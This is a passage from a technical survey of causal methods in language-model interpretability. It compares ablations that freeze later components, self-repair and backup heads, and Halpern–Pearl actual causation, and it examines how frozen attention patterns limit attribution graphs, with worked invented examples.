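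The exact layer is less stable than the general region. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three prompts, and the peak falls at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. This is a problem for the claim that the model stores the fact in one layer, but less of a problem for claims about actual causes, because each prompt is a separate context and the model may reach the same answer by different routes.

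Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer, and in GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18 based on the tracing results. ROME could make the model treat a false statement as true, even in reworded prompts. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that successful edits at a recommended location do not show that the location is necessary or the best one. According to *KnowledgeDebugger*, work from 2023 found that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer causal tracing identifies.

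The Halpern–Pearl framework offers one reason why causal tracing results and editing success could differ. Restoring or freezing an activation sets a variable to a value and leaves the model's other equations unchanged, while editing weights replaces an equation for every prompt. A successful edit shows that the new equation can produce the new answer, but the cause of the old answer depends on the equations the model had before the edit.

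## Ablating a component while later layers are frozen

Severed causal tracing blocks a restored state's influence by holding later MLPs at corrupted values. Direct-effect ablation is similar, but it starts from a clean run, removes one component's contribution to the output, and holds every later component at its clean value. In an ordinary ablation, the later components recompute and may compensate for the loss. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that this compensation can hide most of a component's influence. Freezing the later components reveals that influence, but it can also make a component qualify as a cause when most people would say it made no difference.

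### Direct and total effects

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that lacks the information it carried, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. The total effect is the change in the score when later components recompute. The direct effect is the change when they all keep their clean values, so it is a natural direct effect with every later component as a mediator.

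Let c be the component's clean output at the last position of the prompt and c′ the replacement. The direct effect needs no second run, because the final state of the residual stream is a sum of contributions and the replacement changes that sum by c′ − c. If the experimenter also keeps the final normalization scale at its clean value σ,

direct effect = w · (c′ − c) / σ,

where w is the direction in the stream that raises the score. Components at earlier positions have no direct effect, because their influence can reach the last position only through an attention head.

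If ablating a component while later components are frozen removes the answer on a particular prompt, the frozen components provide a witness for the ablated one, as in path patching to the output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect of an ablation minus its direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

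### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction relative to the average logit. For each attention and MLP layer, they calculated the direct contribution to this score at the last token, then ablated the layer using its outputs on 15 other prompts.

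For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it.

To find the reason, McGrath and colleagues measured each later layer's direct contribution before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit in the clean run, which they call erasure, and these MLPs lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was ablated.

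In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. Attention layers contributed much of the response when an early layer was ablated, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less.

These scores are changes in a logit, so they do not measure how often an ablation would have changed the top prediction, with or without freezing. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causality may help answer this question.

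### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues had already found compensation in GPT-2 small. To check for further copies of the three name mover heads, they knocked out all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. They let the rest of the network recompute, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged network to find which heads were now supporting "Mary", and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Despite the label, all eight were already active before the knockout. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One mostly copied the first "John", and another seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which was also "John".

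Some of these eight heads therefore still promote "Mary" when frozen at their clean values, and others may still promote "John". The three backup heads whose effects hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main name movers look more like additional contributors than like idle backups such as Billy's rock.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages robustness. McGrath and colleagues argue against this explanation because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensates.

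Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation. They observed backup heads copying names in more general text, without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. They suggest that the stream carries a signal that a name still needs copying, and that the first head to copy the name removes the signal. The backup head then has nothing to respond to, just as Billy's rock has no intact bottle to hit. Rushing and Nanda call this explanation speculative and mention evidence against it, including their impression that other heads do not compensate for previous token heads and induction heads.

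### Compensation on ordinary text

The early studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, ablating one head at a time, and found partial self-repair for many heads. They also found it in several other model families, though part of the self-repair came from the final normalization step rather than a later head or MLP.

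The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. An average rate of self-repair is therefore a poor guide to whether a head was decisive on a particular prompt.

Some of this self-repair came from later components that stopped counteracting the ablated one, rather than from backups. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the later component no longer subtracts 0.7x. They call this anti-erasure.

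They found neurons that behaved this way in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On tokens where this layer compensated most for the loss of one head, the neuron with the largest response had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the clean run, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron alone offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and in the Pythia-160M test no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

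In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that later layers also oppose earlier ones when nothing is ablated. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

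Two layers could oppose each other because both respond to something earlier. To test for a direct link, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled a layer's contribution in the input to the next layer. The next layer opposed the contribution more when they doubled it and less when they shrank it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network.

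A single layer can therefore oppose the layer before it in the clean run and partly replace that layer when it is ablated. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism. They measured directions in the residual stream, not effects on an answer, so their results do not show how often freezing would change a causal verdict. But the results do make it less safe to assume that a later layer was inactive in the clean run. In Llama 3.1 8B, several pairs of neighbouring layers typically opposed each other even on the tokens with the least correction.

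### Two circuits with the same scores

Two invented circuits show that backup and erasure have different implications for a frozen run. In both, d is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the answer is "Mary" if d > 0. An early name mover adds 3 to d.

In the first circuit, a backup adds 3 only if the name mover is absent.

| Run | Name mover | Backup | Rest of network | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
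| Clean | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Name mover ablated | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Name mover ablated, backup frozen | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second circuit, the later component is a suppressor that subtracts 3 only if the name mover is present.

| Run | Name mover | Suppressor | Rest of network | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Name mover ablated | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Name mover ablated, suppressor frozen | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

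In both circuits, the total effect is 0 and the direct effect is −3. The last run in each gives a witness for the name mover under the modified definition, so the name mover is an actual cause of "Mary" winning.

This verdict is reasonable in the backup circuit for the same reason as in the story of Suzy and Billy. The name mover supplied the lead that "Mary" had, and the backup supplied nothing. Holding the backup at 0, its actual value, shows what the name mover did.

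The suppressor circuit resembles an example that Halpern takes from a later paper by Hitchcock, who presented it as a counterexample to his own account. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. With A for the antidote, P for the poison and S for survival, the equations are

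P = A; S = A ∨ ¬P.

Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and Victim would have survived anyway. But if we hold the poison at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, Victim dies. Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, the antidote is therefore a cause of survival. Halpern considers this unreasonable, because the antidote only neutralized a threat that it had triggered. He gets the intuitive answer, that the antidote is not a cause, by ranking contingencies by how normal they are.

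The name mover corresponds to the antidote in Bodyguard, and the suppressor corresponds to the poison. The name mover both triggers the suppressor's push towards "John" and cancels it. In the frozen run, the name mover meets the formal definition of a cause, but it is a spurious one if we judge it as most people judge Bodyguard.

The verdict can be defended as an answer to the question of what offset the suppressor's push in the clean run. The name mover did offset it, just as the antidote made the poison in the coffee harmless. But this doesn't show that the name mover gave "Mary" an advantage that the model would otherwise have lacked.

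The definitions cannot distinguish the two circuits because the circuits are mathematically the same. In every run, the suppressor contributes 3 less than the backup and the rest of the network contributes 3 more, so the two tables differ only by a constant moved from one column to the other. The Halpern–Pearl conditions depend on which settings of the variables produce the outcome, and relabelling a value of 0 as −3 does not change that.

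The distinction between a backup and a suppressor here depends on the choice of zero. A contribution of zero to a logit difference has a natural meaning, since the component favours neither name. It is harder to interpret a head whose whole output is zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value for a head, because later components may rely on its average output as a constant. Calling a component inactive therefore requires specifying a baseline.

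### The railway switch

The verdict can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Halpern compares three models of this story, each with a variable F for the flip and a variable A for the arrival.

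| Variables for the tracks | Is the flip a cause of the arrival? |
|---|---|
| T: which track the train takes | No, under all three definitions |
| LB and RB: whether each track is blocked | Yes under the original and updated definitions, no under the modified one |
| LT and RT: whether the train takes each track | Yes, under all three definitions |

In the first model, the train arrives whatever value T has, so freezing T makes no difference. In the second, neither track is actually blocked. The older definitions allow the contingency in which the left-hand track is blocked, and the arrival then depends on the flip. The modified definition rules out this contingency because it changes LB from its actual value of 0. If both tracks are actually blocked, the flip is a cause of the train's failure to arrive under the older definitions, which allow the contingency in which the left-hand track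 is clear, but not under the modified definition.

In the third model, F = 1, RT = 1 and LT = 0. Setting F to 0 while holding LT at 0 leaves the train on neither track, so it doesn't arrive. This contingency holds LT at its actual value, and all three definitions allow it, though it is hard to imagine where the train would be.

Whether a component counts as an actual cause can depend on how the experimenter divides the network into variables. Suppose an early component determines which of two heads in one attention layer copies "Mary" to the output. If the whole layer is one variable, ablating the early component doesn't change the layer's output, so freezing the layer has no effect. But if each head is a separate variable, the experimenter can ablate the early component while holding the unused head at its clean value of zero. Neither head then copies the name, so the network no longer outputs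 "Mary" and the early component counts as an actual cause.

McGrath and colleagues used attention layers as their units, while Wang and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, used individual heads. Their experiments could therefore lead to different conclusions about a component that only redirects information, even if all their measurements were correct.

### Preemption and switching

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, argue that Suzy's throw and a switch are hard to tell apart because existing definitions each get one of them wrong. They use a light with two circuits, where the switch S determines which one carries the current:

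C₁ = S; C₂ = ¬S; Y = C₁ ∨ C₂.

The light is on in either position. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the switch as a cause, because the light depends on S when C₂ is held at its actual value of 0. This is the railway model with LT and RT renamed. An earlier definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids the mistake by requiring that the alternative value not itself produce the outcome. But that rule also excludes Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown.

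Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition with three main conditions.

- Changing the candidate cause must remove the outcome, possibly with other variables held fixed. The held variables can take non-actual values, but they must be ones that changing the cause alone would not affect. The set must also contain nothing superfluous.
- A path must lead from the cause to the outcome, and every intermediate variable on it must change and be a cause in its own right.
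- The alternative value must not meet the same conditions when it is the actual value.

The switch fails the first condition because both circuits depend on it, so neither can be held fixed, and the light stays on. Suzy's throw passes because Billy's throw does not depend on hers. With Billy's throw set to 0, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, and her rock hitting the bottle is an intermediate cause. Billy's throw fails the second condition. To make the bottle depend on it, we must set Suzy's hit to 0, but changing his throw to 0 then leaves "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0.

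The result for Suzy depends on how much detail the model contains. Lee and Bareinboim consider a coarse version, Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where X is the event that acts first and B is the backup. With B fixed at 1, this becomes Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is always true, like the outcome of a switch. They conclude that any definition that rejects switches as causes must also reject preempting causes in such a model. To recover the usual verdict, the modeller has to add variables that trace how the outcome came about, or distinguish different ways it could occur.

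For Suzy's throw to count as a cause under this definition, the model needs a variable for Billy's throw that hers does not affect, as well as intermediate variables for the two hits. Suppose the model includes both hits but treats Billy's throw as a fixed background fact. Changing Suzy's throw then changes both hits, which leaves no variable to hold fixed. The bottle breaks anyway, so her throw does not count as a cause.

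Lee and Bareinboim's definition severely restricts direct-effect ablation because it does not allow an experimenter to hold components that respond to the ablation. Freezing a component at its clean value makes a difference only if the component would otherwise respond. In both invented circuits, the name mover would fail their test.

Adding one variable to each circuit lets Lee and Bareinboim's definition distinguish the backup circuit from the suppressor circuit. Suppose the later component also needs a signal K from elsewhere in the network, which is 1 in the clean run and which the name mover does not affect. In the backup circuit, setting K to 0 disables the backup, so ablating the name mover gives d = −1 and "Mary" loses. The name mover is now a cause. In the suppressor circuit, ablating the name mover gives d = 2 whether K is 0 or 1, because the suppressor has nothing to suppress,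 so the name mover is still not a cause. In an experiment, this would mean finding an independent input to the later component and switching it off without disturbing the name mover.

Lee and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for applying their definition and illustrate it on randomly generated models with up to 20 variables. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables if the number of inputs to each variable and the length of the longest path stay bounded. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs at every text position, and a late component takes input from nearly all earlier ones through the residual stream. GPT-2's activations are also continuous vectors, while the definition assumes that each variable has a finite set of values. The algorithm therefore suits small causal models that summarize part of a network better than it suits the network itself.

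### Inspecting the frozen components

An experimenter can learn more about a frozen component by recording its direct contribution both in the clean run and in a run where the other component is ablated and nothing is frozen.

| Contribution in the clean run | Change after the ablation | What a clean freeze does |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Begins to support the answer | Keeps an idle backup idle |
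| Supports the answer | Supports it more | Keeps its actual support and blocks the increase |
| Opposes the answer | Opposes it less | Preserves opposition that the ablated component triggered |
| Any value | None | Makes no difference |

The first row corresponds to Billy's rock and the third to Assassin's poison. In the second row, both components were already contributing, and the later one's actual contribution did not depend entirely on the ablated component. Holding the later component at its clean value is therefore less artificial than in the third row.

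A clean recording alone cannot establish that one component drives another, because a third component could be driving both. Rushing and Nanda therefore count a later component's opposition as erasure only if the earlier component causes it. The run after the ablation tests for this link, and the rescaling used by Patrawala and colleagues tests it more gradually. The earlier component drives the later one's opposition if that opposition grows and shrinks with the earlier contribution. A later component whose support appears only as the earlier contribution disappears behaves like a backup.

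When an ablation both activates backups and weakens suppressors, as in Chinchilla, the modified definition allows the experimenter to freeze only the backups and let the suppressors recompute. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to d, a suppressor that it drives subtracts 2, an idle backup adds 0, and the rest of the network subtracts 1, so d = 1. Ablating the name mover with nothing frozen changes the suppressor's contribution to 0 and the backup's to 2, so d is still 1. Freezing both gives d = −3. Freezing only the backup gives d = −1, so "Mary" loses even without the suppressor's contribution, and the case for the name mover as a cause does not depend on the questionable step of freezing the suppressor.

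If the rest of the network added 1 instead of subtracting 1, the clean score would be 3. Freezing both later components would give d = −1, but freezing only the backup would give d = 1. "Mary" would then lose only in a run where the suppressor is frozen at its clean output even though the name mover has been ablated.

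## Frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Direct-effect ablation freezes whole attention heads and MLPs at their clean values. Within each head, attribution graphs freeze only the attention pattern, so the head attends to the same positions but the vectors it moves can still respond to a change.

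In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons awkward variables for an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a separate network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

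a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training reduces the gap between ŷ^ℓ and the real MLP output while penalizing feature activity.

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model, in which attention still runs normally. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

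A model that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalization denominators (the numbers that rescale the residual stream) at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. All its activations and logits then match the original's exactly.

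*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a later application of the method, points out that the match between the two models' outputs holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the two models work the same way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so the outputs would match even if the transcoders were poor. An error term is another kind of freeze, because the part of the MLP's output it represents cannot respond when a feature changes.

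### Edges and stop-gradients

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is called a virtual weight. The virtual weight is the amount that one unit of s adds directly to the input of t, before JumpReLU is applied.

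The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the sum of the contributions of all routes from s to t that do not pass through another feature. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which carries the vector forward unchanged, or goes through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by an attention weight and by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The virtual weight therefore includes the prompt's attention weights, so the same pair of features can have a different virtual weight on another prompt.

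There are too many routes to list, but a single backward pass from the target gives their sum. A backward pass computes derivatives by working back through the network. Ameisen and colleagues place stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs exclude effects that pass through other features, and the other two remove the remaining nonlinearities.

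The remaining computation is linear, so the derivative gives the exact effect of a change of any size, provided that everything frozen stays frozen. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They describe the edges as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention pattern.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its input, so an edge can be read as a test of actual causation, although neither team reads it this way. Suppose that a source contributes 6 to a target, everything else contributes −2, and the target is active if its input exceeds 1. The input is 4, so the target is active. Removing the source while freezing everything else lowers the input to −2, and the target switches off. The frozen parts all keep their actual values, so this is a witness under the modified definition, and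 the source is an actual cause of the target being active. However, the target's activation is an event in the transcoder, and the original model might not use that feature.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

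### What a frozen pattern leaves out

Consider one head writing to one position, with attention weights A = (A₁, A₂, …), values v = (v₁, v₂, …) and output Av = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + …. Removing a feature can change the weights to A′ and the values to v′. The output then changes by

A′v′ − Av = A(v′ − v) + (A′ − A)v + (A′ − A)(v′ − v).

The first term is the effect of the new values under the old weights, and the second is the effect of the new weights on the old values. The third appears only when both change. Freezing the pattern sets A′ equal to A, so only the first term remains.

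Freezing the attention pattern can change the measured effect of removing a feature. In an invented example, a head attends to two positions with weights A = (0.9, 0.1) and single-number values v = (10, 0), so it outputs 9. Removing a feature changes the values to (4, 0) and the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and the output falls to 2, a drop of 7. With the pattern frozen, the output is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, a drop of 5.4. The frozen run leaves out a change of −4 from the new weights alone and +2.4 from the weights and values changing together, which add up to the missing −1.6.

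Freezing can also exaggerate an effect. In the second head, A = (0.5, 0.5) and v = (8, 0), which gives an output of 4. Removing a feature halves the first value but moves all the attention to the first position, so A′ = (1, 0) and v′ = (4, 0). The output is still 4, but the run with frozen attention gives 2.

In the third head, the feature affects only where the head attends. The values stay at (10, 0) while the weights change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

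| What removing the feature changes | Clean output | Pattern recomputed | Pattern frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value, less attention to it | 9 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Lower value, more attention to it | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Same value, less attention to it | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Let the outcome φ be that the output exceeds 3. In the first and third rows, the feature is a but-for cause, but a researcher who tests only with the pattern frozen would miss it.

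In the second row, the feature is not a but-for cause, but the outcome disappears in the run with the attention pattern frozen. Because the pattern is frozen at its actual value, the feature is an actual cause under the modified definition, provided that the pattern is a separate variable. Whether this verdict is reasonable depends on why the attention moved. If the feature had been keeping the head from attending fully to its position, the feature resembles the antidote in Bodyguard, which neutralized a poison that was there only because of the antidote. In that case, the feature is a spurious cause when judged by its overall contribution.

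A head with a backup source could produce a similar table. Suppose both positions contain the name "Mary" and the head attends only to the first. If the first copy disappears, the head attends to the second instead and its output doesn't change. The first copy supplied the name in the clean run, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and freezing the pattern correctly identifies that copy as a cause.

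These errors do not disappear when the change is small. For a feature with activation f, the product rule gives

d(Av)/df = A(dv/df) + (dA/df)v,

and freezing drops the second part however little f changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near a point and less so further away. That comparison is too favourable where attention is concerned. The two models agree exactly on the prompt, but they can respond differently to even the smallest change.

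### Prompts that depend on where the model attends

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs account for the information that attention heads move between positions, but not for why the heads move it. They defend freezing the attention patterns because it separates what the model does given those patterns from how the patterns arise. They chose case studies in which the patterns were not the interesting part, and report that the limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases.

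In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token straight to the "Sally" logit, but it does not show why the model attended to that token. The usual explanation is an induction head, which attends to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Older methods could uncover this mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues regard the result as a kind of regression. Like the feature in the third row of the table, the first "Aunt" affects where the head attends, not what it copies. If removing the first "Aunt" would have changed the answer, the graph has missed a but-for cause.

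A multiple-choice question produced a similar failure. The model was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. The graph traced "B" back to the token "B" in the list of options and to features that respond to text after "(b)". This explains how the model produced the letter, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

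The third case is less certain. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters, but "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that "National" acts mainly through attention patterns. This is plausible, since the N is already in the prompt and "National" supplies none of the remaining letters. But a word that had no effect would have equally weak edges, so it is impossible to determine from the graph alone which explanation is correct.

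By default, the graphs also omit every feature that is inactive on the prompt, which amounts to freezing those features at zero. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and do not appear in the graph, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". If removing the Jordan features would let the "can't answer" features activate and so prevent the answer, then the Jordan features are but-for causes of the answer, and holding the "can't answer" features at zero would hide this effect.

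### Constrained and iterative patching

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features and inserting the result into the original model.

A cross-layer feature is harder to patch because it writes to many layers. If the experimenter added its contribution at each layer during a forward pass, some of the effect could be counted twice, since the MLP in layer 3 may already respond to what changed in layer 2. Constrained patching avoids this. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, calculates their MLP outputs in advance by changing only the feature's contribution, and holds the outputs at those values. Layers after the range are recomputed. The MLPs within the range can't respond to the change, so apart from the feature's contribution, their outputs belong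 to W and keep their actual values.

The choice of range therefore affects the result. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" influences the answer mostly through features for "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended over those layers, because the intermediate features could no longer respond.

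In iterative patching, the experimenter instead recomputes the features within the range as the change spreads, and features that were inactive in the clean run can become active. This method captures more indirect effects but repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking particular edges. Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained patching and a version for direct effects.

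The patching results mostly agreed with the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 left the size pathway mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

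Two further choices make such results harder to interpret as tests of actual causation. First, Ameisen and colleagues typically set features to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero often changed too little. In the acronym case they used −1 times the original value, but the "say _A" group had only a minor effect until they used −5. Transcoder features are never negative on real prompts, so these runs do not show what would have happened if the feature had been absent. Second, for each group of features in the acronym case, they reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

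### What the patching experiments cannot detect

Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their clean values throughout these experiments, so a graph and its test both assume that the patterns stay fixed. For the first invented head, the graph and the patching experiment both give a drop of 5.4, though the real drop is 7. For the second, both give a drop of 2 when the real model would show none. For the third, both show no effect when the real model would show one. Agreement between the graph and the experiment is therefore no evidence that the attention pattern was unimportant.

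The experiments also test direct edges only weakly. Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention frozen, these edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input. Suppose a graph shows feature A raising feature B, B raising C, and C raising the score of a token. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically. A fall in C and the token's score is more informative, because it depends on MLPs that the experimenter has left free to respond.

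Two additional runs would separate the effects of values and weights. For the first invented head, they complete this table:

| | Clean values | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 9 | 3.6 |
| Changed weights | 5 | 2 |

The patching experiments fill only the top row. The bottom right cell is an ordinary ablation, in which the model recomputes attention. To fill the bottom left cell, the experimenter records the attention pattern from that ablation and inserts it into the clean run. If the answer then disappears, the pattern is a but-for cause of the answer. This run is not a witness for the feature, because the feature still has its actual value. Likewise, the final pass of path patching is usually not a witness for the sender.

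Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They first calculated how much each feature should influence every later one. To do this, they took the absolute values of the edges, scaled them so that each node's inputs summed to 1, and added up the strength of every path between two nodes. If N is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence matrix is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.

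They then ablated each feature in the graph with constrained patching, from the layer where the feature reads its input to two layers later, and measured the relative change in later features. Over 20 prompts, predicted influence and measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

This is good evidence that the graphs can rank features by influence when the attention patterns stay unchanged. Some of the agreement is probably built in, because the test includes pairs of features with direct edges. The measure also doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, and a high rank does not show that removing one feature would switch another off. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of layers arbitrary, and in other tests the agreement with the original model worsened as effects passed through more layers.

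### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the second half of the problem, which is how the attention patterns arise. A head's comparison of a query with a key gives an attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores for all positions into the attention weights. Apart from normalization, the query and key are linear functions of the residual stream. If one writes the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the expansion as

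score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j s_ij + bias terms,

where z_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, z_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, and s_ij depends only on the model's weights. Kamath and colleagues call such a breakdown QK attribution, and theirs has additional terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

Each pair of features behaves like an AND gate. If z_i = 2, z_j = 3 and s_ij = 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, and removing either feature removes all of it. There is no natural way to divide this contribution between the two features.

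QK attribution is useful only if one knows which heads mattered. In the original graphs, an edge can combine many routes through heads in successive layers, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. Edges then connect only neighbouring layers, and each edge splits into separate parts for the residual stream, the MLP and each attention head. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so these edges may hold only for very small changes to the prompt's activations.

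Kamath and colleagues applied this method to the prompts that the original graphs had failed to explain. For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, mainly through an interaction between "first name" features and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

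On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context involved choosing between options. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not determine how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

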